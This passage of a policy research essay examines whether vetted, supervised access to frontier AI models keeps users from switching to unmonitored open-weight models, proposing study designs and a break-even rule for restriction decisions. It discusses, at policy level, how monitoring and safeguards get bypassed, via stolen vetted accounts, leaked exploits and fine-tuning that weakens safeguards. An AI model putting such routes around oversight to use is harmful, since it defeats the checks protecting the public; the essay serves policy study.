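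The delay matters much less if the firm applies before it needs access, because Anthropic approves a service once rather than for each client. Waiting times have changed, however. Anthropic promised decisions within two business days in an early version of its page and within seven in the October version. By December the target was back to two days for Defense Access, but Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. While applicants for the higher tiers wait, Anthropic gives them any lower tier they qualify for, so they have less reason to look elsewhere.

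Price is a weaker reason for security workers to leave. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, about nine times GLM-5.2's July price but less than the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI offers credits to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, although *Apply for Daybreak access credits* doesn't promise that an applicant will receive any. Most companies that have explained a switch to open models cited cost, and these credits don't cover ordinary business work such as sorting emails.

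Privacy is harder to provide because supervision requires someone to be able to see the work. Anthropic logs each time a person looks at stored Mythos data, and reviewers can't alter the log. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. After talking to more than 100 enterprise customers, the company said many of them, "especially in regulated industries", still found it difficult to use models with data retention, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. This is good evidence that logging puts off some legitimate customers, but it doesn't show whether they turned to open models.

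Anthropic's answer is a system that monitors requests automatically while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. It wasn't yet generally available in early December. Until it is, some customers can use the security programme with an exemption under which Anthropic keeps no data. This may persuade a bank to join instead of running its own model, but it leaves Anthropic with no record to check if it later suspects misuse. Each privacy concession may keep more users in the programme but reduce what can be learned from their participation.

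An operator can shorten its queue, lower its price and store less data, but it can't let users take the model away without losing control of it. The MAIAM proposal lists uses of open weights, including adapting a model to a neglected language and repeating an experiment exactly. A sandbox could offer some of this through hosted fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A sandbox operator, unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, could check every modified version for such damage before anyone used it. But the operator would still decide which changes to allow and how long to keep the old version running.

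An operator also can't guarantee that access will last. The June order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so even partners that had passed Anthropic's checks lost the model. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced it had restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations". Any foreign partners outside that set would have learned that passing a company's vetting doesn't protect them from a government's decision.

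OpenAI's terms for business customers let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. In an August help page, OpenAI said that applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal. It also apologised to some individual users who had lost access because of an error in its verification process. Anthropic lets failed applicants reapply after seven days. Even approved users who keep their access may lose the model they rely on, since OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

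A security team can protect itself by keeping a vetted account for daily work and a downloaded model for emergencies, much as Hugging Face advised. The team would then count both as a success for the vetted programme and as a download of the open model, so a useful measure of retention has to include how much work the team does with each model.

### Who accepts supervision

Whether a refused user accepts supervision depends heavily on why she wanted the model. A defender with nothing to hide may object more to the paperwork than to being monitored. A hospital may accept oversight in principle but be unable to send patients' records to another company. A start-up that switched to an open-weight model to save money won't come back for a programme that charges more. A fraudster will apply only if he thinks he can deceive the people who run the checks.

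A sandbox can therefore attract most refused users but remove very little of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 refused people are using an open model. Ninety are legitimate and cause 0.01 units of harm each, through accidents such as leaked files. The other ten are malicious and cause one unit each, so total harm is 10.9 units. If a sandbox attracts 70 of the legitimate users and none of the malicious ones, harm falls only to 10.2 units, or by about 6%, even if those 70 never have another accident. Stopping one malicious user would reduce harm by 1 unit, compared with 0.7 from the sandbox.

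The result depends on which harm the regulator wants to prevent. Nearly all of the risk of employees leaking client data comes from well-meaning people, so for a regulator worried about those leaks, a sandbox that attracts 70 of the 90 would be a great success. Gomes's survey evidence concerns this kind of problem. Little of it applies to cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are the reasons developers give for restricting their strongest models.

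Supervised access could still make malicious users easier to find. In the example, the malicious share of the open model's users rises from one in ten to one in three after the sandbox opens. A company that hosts open models could then examine requests for attack tools more closely and bother fewer innocent customers. This doesn't help with people who run a model on their own machines. A sandbox could also reduce harm from people who never use it, if defenders inside it fix flaws that those people would have exploited.

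Some people with bad intentions keep using commercial AI services after a refusal. Check Point Research found in early 2026 that many members of criminal forums stayed with these services because running their own models was so difficult. More of these people may leave as open models get easier to use, and vetted access gives them no reason to stay.

### How supervised access could make things worse

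Criminals already run their own requests through other companies' AI accounts, and a stolen vetted account would be worth more to them than an ordinary one because its relaxed safeguards block fewer requests. The programmes' security rules seem designed to guard against such theft. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, and Anthropic limits the number of people who can use its higher tiers. These measures reduce the danger but can't remove it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the company's checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

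Results can leak even if nobody shares or steals an account. A tester who builds a working exploit during an approved job can copy it, and the developer's logs won't show what happens to the copy. Users can also take away new skills. In the hacking trial that RAND ran for AISI, novices gained most on the opening questions, possibly because the AI taught them some basics. Someone who learns under supervision what to ask could later put the same questions to an open model at home. Nobody appears to have followed approved users after they left a programme, so we can't say how often this happens. Most Red Team applicants already have to show that they can do this work, which limits how much the programme can add to their skills.

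Supervised access can also increase total use. A charity that receives free credits may scan code that it would otherwise never have checked. This is usually welcome, but it has a downside if the scans find flaws faster than software companies can deliver fixes. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 can turn some published fixes into working attacks before users have installed them. A programme that doubled the number of published fixes would give attackers with an open model twice as much material, unless the fixes also reached users faster.

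A vetted programme may even push some people towards open models. Once professionals have their own route, a developer can keep strict filters on its public service with fewer complaints from large customers. Anthropic warned on its October page that these filters may interrupt work such as malware analysis for anyone outside the programme. That gives a student or part-time volunteer who never applies more reason to download an open model. If the developer would otherwise have relaxed its public filters, the programme may drive individuals away while keeping large organisations from switching.

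Vetted access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that these companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that isn't approved may have to use whatever open model it can get to compete with approved rivals. It would have a commercial reason to switch even if a closed model's filters had never blocked its requests.

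### What the figures leave out

Neither company's programme pages include counts of applications, approvals or refusals, or any information about what rejected applicants did next. The published numbers, such as the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos access in June, show how many users a programme serves, or hopes to serve, but not how many of them would otherwise have used an open model.

An approval rate isn't enough to judge retention, because it leaves out people who never apply. Suppose filters block 6,000 people doing legitimate work, 1,000 of them apply for vetted access, and the developer approves 900. The approval rate is 90%, but the programme has reached only 15% of the people it could help. The other 5,100 may have given up the work, moved to another closed service or downloaded an open model. The developer can't tell these outcomes apart from its logs, because in each case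 the person stops sending requests.

Usage figures for approved members, by contrast, would overstate how many people the programme kept from switching, because some members would have waited or found another closed service without it. A developer with more eligible applicants than places could estimate that number by offering the places at random. Anthropic currently admits people based on their evidence, so those it accepts already differ from those it turns away, and comparing what the two groups do afterwards would be weak evidence of the effect of access.

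## Designing a study that could settle the question

No developer appears to have assigned vetted access at random, so nobody has yet tested directly whether it keeps people from switching to open models. Researchers in other fields have faced a similar problem when measuring how many people switch to an alternative after an authority closes off one option. Their studies offer methods that AI researchers could borrow, and some warnings.

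### Crime, painkillers and banned forums

When police patrol one street more heavily, thieves may move to the next. Criminologists call this displacement. The opposite, diffusion of benefits, happens when crime also falls in places that got no extra attention. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, cameras and street closures. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reports that 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" either effect, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

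Bowers and colleagues then pooled 16 studies of local policing that compared the area where police acted, a "catchment" area that crime might move to, and a separate control area. For each of the first two areas they calculated:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a \times d}{b \times c}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of crimes in the area before and after the police acted, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for the control area. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 70 on the patrolled streets, rise from 100 to 105 in the catchment area and stay at 100 in the control area. The ratios are 1.43 for the patrolled streets, where crime fell relative to the control area, and 0.95 for the catchment area, where it rose. In the real studies, crime fell significantly where police acted. The change in catchment areas was in the direction of diffusion but wasn't statistically significant.

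A much larger experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive twice the usual police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. To look for displacement, they compared untreated streets within 250 metres of a treated one with streets farther away. They estimate that the measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets but raised the city's total by about 800, or 2%, though the true change could have been zero. Property crime accounted for the increase, while violent crime appeared to fall. They suggest that thieves go elsewhere because their motive lasts, while a crime of passion may never happen if police are nearby at the time.

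A study of AI could make the same three-way comparison between a restricted model, its likely substitutes and models that the restriction shouldn't affect. Researchers couldn't identify the substitutes by physical distance, because anyone with an internet connection can download an open model. They would have to identify them by what users need and can run. If motive matters in the same way, a firm with software to finish will switch more readily than somebody who asked for malware out of curiosity, though nobody has tested this.

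The change to OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, shows how a restriction can meet its immediate aim without reducing total harm. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced the original pill with one that was hard to crush or dissolve, and misuse fell by about 40%. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states by how common misuse had been beforehand, from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Until 2010, heroin deaths were similar in high- and low-misuse states and followed the same trend. Afterwards they rose faster where misuse had been more common. Each percentage-point fall in misuse caused by the new pill led to an estimated 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, and total overdose deaths didn't change.

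Other opioid policies changed at about the same time. To rule them out, Alpert and colleagues checked whether earlier misuse of painkillers in general predicted the rise in heroin deaths. It didn't, which points to OxyContin in particular. Their estimate that the new pill explains as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths up to 2013 is less certain, because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country. An AI study could likewise compare firms by how much they relied on a model before its withdrawal. The effect would probably differ in size, because Purdue was the only maker of OxyContin, while a user who loses one closed model can often buy another.

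Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that Reddit had shut out, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the websites their members set up. They compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after, leaving out 15 days on either side because people were signing up in bursts. Daily posts fell by 55% of the earlier average in the r/The_Donald community and 73% in the r/Incels community. People who kept the same username also posted less. But the share of toxic posts rose by about 32% among the r/The_Donald users whom the researchers could match, while it did not change significantly among the matched r/Incels users.

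The number of people who switch to open models could therefore fall while what they do becomes more dangerous, so a study needs to measure both. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed each community to only one destination, so they couldn't distinguish people who went elsewhere from people who quit. An AI study that tracked only GLM would likewise count people who moved to Kimi as having quit. Their Reddit study also had no unaffected community for comparison, so they used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the bans.

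### Offering sandbox places at random

The strongest design is a lottery among eligible applicants. Suppose 1,710 security workers have applied for a sandbox that can't admit them all at once. A computer randomly selects half to be offered places immediately, and the rest wait three months. Researchers then ask everyone whether they used an open model for security work in the past 30 days. If 30% of those who waited and 24% of those offered a place say yes, the offer reduced open-model use by 6 percentage points. If only 60% of those offered a place joined, and the offer didn't affect the others, the reduction among those who joined was 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 percentage points.

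The main assumption is that one applicant's offer doesn't affect what another does. It would fail if a tester shared her results with a colleague who was still waiting. Researchers can reduce this risk by randomising whole firms instead of individuals. They can check for it by making offers common in some professional networks and rare in others. If people on the waiting list behave differently where offers are common, other people's offers are affecting them.

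The trial might understate how many people switch to open models when they have no prospect of access, because a tester who expects a place in three months may not bother to set one up. Researchers could test this by giving some of the waiting group a later date. They should also compare how many people in each group stop responding, since those who move work to their own hardware may be the least willing to report it.

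A lottery among applicants can't measure the effect on people who never apply. The developer could reach some of them by inviting a random sample of accounts whose blocked requests appeared legitimate. Criminals would have little reason to accept, so the result would still apply mainly to lawful users.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

A developer that won't assign access by lottery may still have a strict admission rule. Suppose it scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably very similar, so a sudden drop in open-model use at 70 would be good evidence that access caused the drop. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

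This design works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off and applicants cannot place themselves just above it. An unusual cluster of scores at 70 or 71 would suggest that some applicants, or the staff who score them, are manipulating the scores. A jump in firm size or experience at the cut-off would also cast doubt on the comparison.

Anthropic's rule that testing firms without the usual evidence must have been registered for at least a year might serve as a cut-off. Researchers could compare firms that were 11 and 13 months old when they first needed access. They should take ages from the company register and include firms that hadn't applied, because a firm that knew the rule might wait to apply. The comparison would last only about a month, until the younger firms became eligible, and there may be too few firms of the right age.

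Even with plenty of applicants, the result would apply only to those near the cut-off. It would help a developer decide whether to move the cut-off slightly, but would be less useful for deciding whether to have a sandbox at all.

### Comparing users before and after an access shock

When researchers cannot assign access themselves, they can compare people who were more affected by a sudden restriction with people who were less affected. They subtract the change in the less affected group from the change in the more affected group. This difference-in-differences method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. That assumption is doubtful if their trends had already diverged beforehand.

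*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this method to study the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5. It followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua identified the models from labels that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds to pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Among the 297 Fable 5 users, 82.3% of labelled pull requests named Fable 5 before the suspension and 0.9% did during it, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After access returned, only 26.9% named Fable 5.

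This is the best evidence so far that most people who lost Fable 5 turned to another closed model. But the labels name only Claude models, so a developer who moved half of her work to GLM-5.2 would still appear to have switched entirely to Opus. The exposed developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day (labeled and unlabeled) before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. They evidently kept working, but they could have moved some of that work to open models.

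A follow-up could check whether the share of pull requests without a Claude label rose more among exposed developers than in a comparison group. That group would need to be people who used Opus during the same three days, because anyone chosen for using Claude on particular days will tend to use it somewhat less later, even if nothing happens to the model.

GLM-5.2 also came out four days after the order. Developers who try a new closed model in its first three days may also be quicker to try a new open one, which would make the suspension's effect look larger than it was. Researchers could check how quickly the same developers took up an earlier open model when no restriction was in force.

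Studies of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban suggest further checks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a software release in the first two business days after the ban, but then recovered. The main finding rests on this one measure, since their total activity showed no clear change. Use of tools that can disguise a person's location or identity rose at the same time. Researchers who ignored such tools would wrongly treat everyone under a ban as having lost access.

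*Beyond Code* (2025) examined whether Italian developers replaced ChatGPT with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, when Italy banned ChatGPT. It split the sample by how well Copilot supported the work and compared the ban's effect in the two groups. Researchers could similarly compare tasks that open models handle well with tasks they handle badly. If users are replacing a closed model with an open one, losing the closed model should disrupt their work less on the tasks that the open model does well.

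### Asking people what they would do

A survey of intentions is the weakest of the four designs, though it is quick and can reach people who leave no records with any AI company. It assumes that people can predict their own behaviour and will describe it honestly. Respondents may say they would download an open model and then find they lack the hardware, or may deny that they already run one against their employer's rules.

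Surveys about past behaviour don't ask people to predict what they would do, but their samples can still be unrepresentative. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users who were in treatment for drug abuse. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs after the pill changed, and 70% of those, or about 35 people, said they had switched to heroin. People who never needed treatment may have responded differently.

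OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, which would let researchers test whether users do what they say they will. Researchers could ask users in January what they expect to use instead, then record what they use in March. If 40% say they will switch to an open model and only 10% do, regulators should give similar answers in future surveys much less weight.

### Testing whether the effect of release depends on access

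A lottery for sandbox places measures the effect of supervised access, but the full claim is that an open-weight release moves more work when such access is missing. Testing it requires variation in both the access and the release, so researchers could run the lottery for several months before and after a major open model comes out. Suppose open-model use rises from 15% to 30% among entrants who aren't offered a place, and from 13% to 22% among those who are. The increases are 15 and 9 points, and the 6-point difference between them is the interaction effect.

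This assumes that nothing else changes the value of a sandbox place at the same time, but a closed developer might relax its public filters that month. Researchers could repeat the comparison around several releases and around dates with no important release. If the effect of an offer changes just as much around the dates without one, the release probably isn't the cause. Older open models would be available throughout, so the result would apply to the new model, not to open weights in general.

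A developer could also randomise early access to a model for a short time. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which developers experiment with partial access before publishing the weights. The developer could randomly assign eligible people an early download, a sandbox place, both or neither. Anyone with an early download could leak the weights, so this design is suitable only for a model that the developer has already decided to publish.

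Each of the four groups has to be large. Blattman and colleagues found that reported crime fell by 57% on streets with both extra policing and better services, but there were only 75 such streets and the result didn't hold up under other methods of analysis.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. To compare two percentages, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

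$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that use an open model, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. For a fall from 30% to 24%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.0036, or about 855.

| What the study must detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Open-model use falls from 30% to 24% | 855 |
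| The same, in firms of five whose staff tend to make similar choices (correlation 0.2) | 1,540 |
| The offer lowers use from 30% to only 26.4%, because 40% of people don't take it up | 2,450 |
| The same 6-point fall at a cut-off, with scores spread evenly around it | 3,420 |
| A 6-point interaction, as in the example above | 1,355 in each of four groups |
| Misuse falls from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |

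The cut-off design needs four times as many people as the lottery because researchers must separate the effect of access from the gradual effect of a higher score. All of these numbers should be larger to allow for dropouts.

A developer with a vetted-access scheme as large as OpenAI's could recruit the few thousand people needed to study switching. Studying misuse would take 94,000 people, split between two groups. Assuming a misuse rate of 1 in 1,000 in one group and half that in the other, researchers would expect only about 47 misusers in the first and 24 in the second. If they detected only half of these misusers, they would need about 94,000 people per group. They would probably also detect misuse more reliably in the sandbox than on private machines, which would bias the comparison at any sample size. The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high for people who have passed an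 identity check.

### Standing in for rare harm

A study can directly test whether people switch to open models when frontier access is restricted, but it has to infer the effect on rare harms from intermediate measures. One is how much hazardous work, such as building exploits, people do where nobody can monitor it. Another is how far consenting testers get through a simulated attack with an open model, compared with their best alternative. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of how much switching adds to successful attacks.

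Estimating risk from simulated attacks assumes that people who switch to open-weight models are about as skilled as the testers and that progress in a simulation leads to real damage. Researchers could check the second assumption against past attacks, although there may be too few well-documented ones for a reliable comparison. They could also check whether different intermediate measures agree.

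OxyContin misuse fell while total overdose deaths didn't, so misuse would have been a misleading intermediate measure. A sandbox trial could mislead in the same way if it counted only the people who stopped using open models. Researchers should record what the remaining users do, or at least how much of their work involves hazardous tasks.

### The data, and how to protect people's privacy

| Data | Who holds them | A way to protect privacy |
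|---|---|---|
| Applications, scores, decisions and dates | The developer that runs the programme | Replace names with study codes and give firm size in broad bands |
| Refusals and use of closed models | Closed developers | Release weekly counts by type of task, not the requests |
| Use of open models through services | Hosts and gateways | Match accounts only for people who have consented |
| Use of open models on private hardware | The participants | Install a counter that reports totals and keeps the text on the machine |
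| Leaks, break-ins and fraud | Victims, insurers, police and security firms | Let an independent body link the records and publish only grouped results |

Download counts can't replace these records. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, but that count doesn't show who downloaded the model, whether they ran it or what they did before.

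The difficult part is following the same person from one service to another. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could match by username only about 20% of users on the new site for r/The_Donald and 13% on the one for r/Incels, and the people they matched had been more active than average. A study whose participants consent to being tracked could do better by giving each person a code to enter with every service. An independent body would hold the list linking codes to names and destroy it when the study ends.

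Some people will agree to a survey but not to a counter on their computer. For sensitive questions, each respondent can toss a coin privately, say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the respondent uses an open model. If 65% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin and the other 15% answered truthfully. That 15% comes from the half who tossed tails, so researchers can estimate that about 30% of all respondents use an open model. However, detecting a fall from 30% to 24% would take about 4,030 people per group with this method, instead of 855 with direct questions.

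### Which results would count

Researchers should publish their criteria before they see the data, including the smallest effect that would matter, such as an interaction of 3 percentage points in unmonitored use. They would then judge the result by its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data.

| Result | What it would mean for the claim about switching |
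|---|---|
| Unmonitored use rises after the release, and the rise is at least 3 points smaller among people with a sandbox offer, with an interval entirely above zero | Support, for the kind of users in the study |
| The interval for the interaction lies entirely below 3 points | Refutation of the claim that supervised access makes an important difference |
| The interval for the rise in unmonitored use without a sandbox lies entirely below 3 points | Refutation of the claim that release moves much work outside monitoring |
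| Any other result, or a failed check on the design | The question stays open |

A statistically insignificant result doesn't by itself refute the claim. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. That is strong evidence against a gain of 5 points but not against one of 3. A study sized to detect a 6-point interaction would have an interval of about 4.2 points either side of its estimate, so even an estimate of zero wouldn't rule out a 3-point effect. Ruling out that effect would take about twice as many people and an estimate of zero or lower.

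Researchers would also need to measure each group's total work across all models, because a rise in open-model use could be work moved from restricted models or new work.

The claim about risk needs separate criteria. It would gain support if a sandbox reduced both hazardous and ordinary unmonitored use, and if tests showed that people could do more damage with the new open model than with their best alternative. If ordinary users returned to monitored services but hazardous work on private machines stayed the same, the trial would support the claim about computing but count against the claim that supervised access reduces the risk. If hazardous work became less common but more sophisticated, researchers would need to measure the damage to determine the effect on harm.

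## Deciding on release or restriction before the evidence is in

A sandbox lottery would take months to run, but the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 three days after its release. Developers and officials usually have to decide before anyone has measured how many people will switch to open models or how much harm they will do with them. They can still work out how much switching and harm it would take for a restriction to backfire.

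### A break-even rule

Suppose a restriction on a closed model blocks some harmful uses. Some of the people responsible move to open models, and the rest give up. The share of the harm that remains is:

$$\frac{H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}} = d \times r$$

Here d is the share of the blocked uses that moves to open models, and r is the average harm per use on open models divided by the average harm per use on the closed model. The restriction lowers harm only if d × r is below 1.

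If 100 harmful uses would each have done one unit of harm, and d is 0.3 and r is 2, then 30 uses move and do 60 units of harm, which is 60% of the original total. If d is 0.6 instead, 60 uses move and do 120 units, so the restriction raises harm by 20%.

Even a weaker open model can have an r above 1, because nobody interrupts a person who runs it at home. The diversion ratio d is for harmful use alone, so the June 2026 traffic figures, which mostly reflect ordinary work, don't measure it.

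Someone who believes d is between 0.1 and 0.6 and r is between 0.5 and 3 can conclude only that between 5% and 180% of the harm would remain. It may be better to measure r first, because if r is below 1, restriction lowers harm even if every blocked user switches.

The rule leaves out the benefits lost through restriction. In the first case above, the restriction prevents 40 units of harm, so it is a net loss if legitimate users lose work worth more than 40. Legitimate users lose little if they can easily switch to a good open substitute, but the restriction also prevents less harm if malicious users can easily switch too.

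It also leaves out people who never used the closed model but might try an open one because of publicity about the restriction. If they add 10 harmful uses in the first case, at two units each, the harm prevented falls from 40 units to 20. Attackers who move to another closed service would need a separate term.

Finally, the rule leaves out the value of delay. Suppose r is 2 all year, and d is 0.1 for the first six months, while open models are still poor substitutes, and 0.6 for the next six. Harm would be 20% of its unrestricted level in the first half of the year and 120% in the second, or 70% over the whole year. It would be lower if the authority lifted the restriction after six months and users came back. Defenders could also use the early months to fix flaws, which would reduce harm on every route.

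A developer deciding whether to withhold a model's weights can use the same rule, with d as the share of would-be misuse that moves to a rival's open model. If rivals already offer an equally dangerous open model and everyone would switch to it, d × r is 1 and withholding the weights prevents no harm.

### Safety policies that already depend on substitution

Some developers' safety policies take account of what rivals have released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which dangerous abilities need safeguards. It focuses most on "net new" risks, meaning harms people couldn't cause with older tools, such as those available in 2021. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons also compares the model's help to novices with what they could do using 2021 tools, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change that baseline.

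However, the framework also covers marginal risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI therefore judges how dangerous a model is against a fixed baseline, but the safeguards it requires can depend on what other providers have released.

Whether loosening safeguards would increase overall risk depends on how many of the blocked uses would move to another model anyway. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's safeguards block 100 equally harmful uses, and a rival publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 100 uses would move to the rival's model, OpenAI could drop its safeguards without adding harm. If only 30 would move, dropping the safeguards would raise the number of harmful uses from 30 to 100. Many of the forum members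 whom Check Point Research studied in early 2026 stayed with commercial services, so the existence of a dangerous rival model is not enough to meet OpenAI's condition.

The policy may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but in August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

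Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and other developers. Meta uses the comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests, and includes the results in its published reports. Because a model can resemble others in its class and still be dangerous, Meta also asks whether it would substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta says it applies the same standards to open and closed deployments, but the framework lists a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated report. In August, Meta said it planned to make that change for Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, by publishing the model's weights (Fortune, 2026).

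Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight developers bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. If closed models keep improving, a model that qualifies for lighter checks in 2028 could be more dangerous than any model available today. The framework partly guards against this with red lines, such as for biological threats, at which a developer should suspend the release.

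Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a release decision that relied directly on substitution. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company ran its own safety tests, fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, and gave four outside organisations early access. None of this revealed greater dangerous capabilities than existing open models had, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

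The tests are good evidence that r is close to 1, meaning someone who misuses the model could do about as much damage with another open model. They provide less evidence about d, because a model that is easier to run or customise could attract people who would never have used the alternatives. Thinking Machines says it considered this possibility, but tests of a model's abilities can't measure how many such people there are.

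### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

If every developer reasoned as Thinking Machines did, the small increases in risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about could still add up. A strong open release may also pressure rivals to match it and give them weights to study and build on. In that case, the developer's marginal risk includes part of the risk from later releases, which tests on the day of release can't measure. A developer could reasonably argue that holding back alone wouldn't help if its rivals would release the same models whatever it did.

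A more hopeful reply is that defences also improve between releases. Tse and colleagues point out that a model too dangerous for one society can be acceptable for a better-prepared one. In cybersecurity, though, defenders have so far struggled to keep up. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that by late May 2026 Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found in their software, but only 75 had been fixed. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. These figures cover only the first weeks of the project, so the proportion fixed may have risen since.

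AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) replies that restrictions need strong evidence of harm, and that there was little evidence open models had materially increased catastrophic risk. Özcan and colleagues answer that the absence of a catastrophe isn't evidence of safety when abilities are improving quickly. Since both pieces appeared in mid-2025, open models have become able to build some complete exploits. That strengthens the case for testing each new model, but it doesn't show that the accumulated risk is already unacceptable.

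A regulator could cap the total increase in risk since a fixed date. Suppose it allows risk to rise by at most 20% above its January 2026 level, and each release adds 3% to the current level. Six releases would raise risk by about 19%, and a seventh would bring the increase to 23%. The regulator would then refuse the seventh developer what it had allowed the other six. The refusal would also achieve little unless it applied to every later release, including those from other countries. A fixed baseline is still useful for deciding when to tighten the rules for everyone or spend more on defence.

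### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The strong performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a public argument in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had already considered trade restrictions in 2025 that would have effectively stopped American companies from using several Chinese developers' models without a licence. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese developers.

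Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July. The copy in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 signatories, not including Google, Amazon or OpenAI. All three appear in the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix problems in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They warn that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". The letter is a policy argument and contains no measurements of switching.

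Anthropic didn't sign, and three days later it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models because would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In terms of the break-even rule, such a ban would block almost no harmful use.

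Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He also says testing would have to be global to be effective. Otherwise, presumably, people could use a dangerous model from a country that didn't test it.

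Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from, unless trade barriers prevent it. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate other markets. By this account, the tariffs prevented substitution inside the United States. A ban on models might be less effective, since downloading a file is easier than importing a car. In 2025, closed models kept most of OpenRouter's traffic even when much cheaper open models had nearly caught up in quality, which suggests that adoption doesn't depend only on quality and price.

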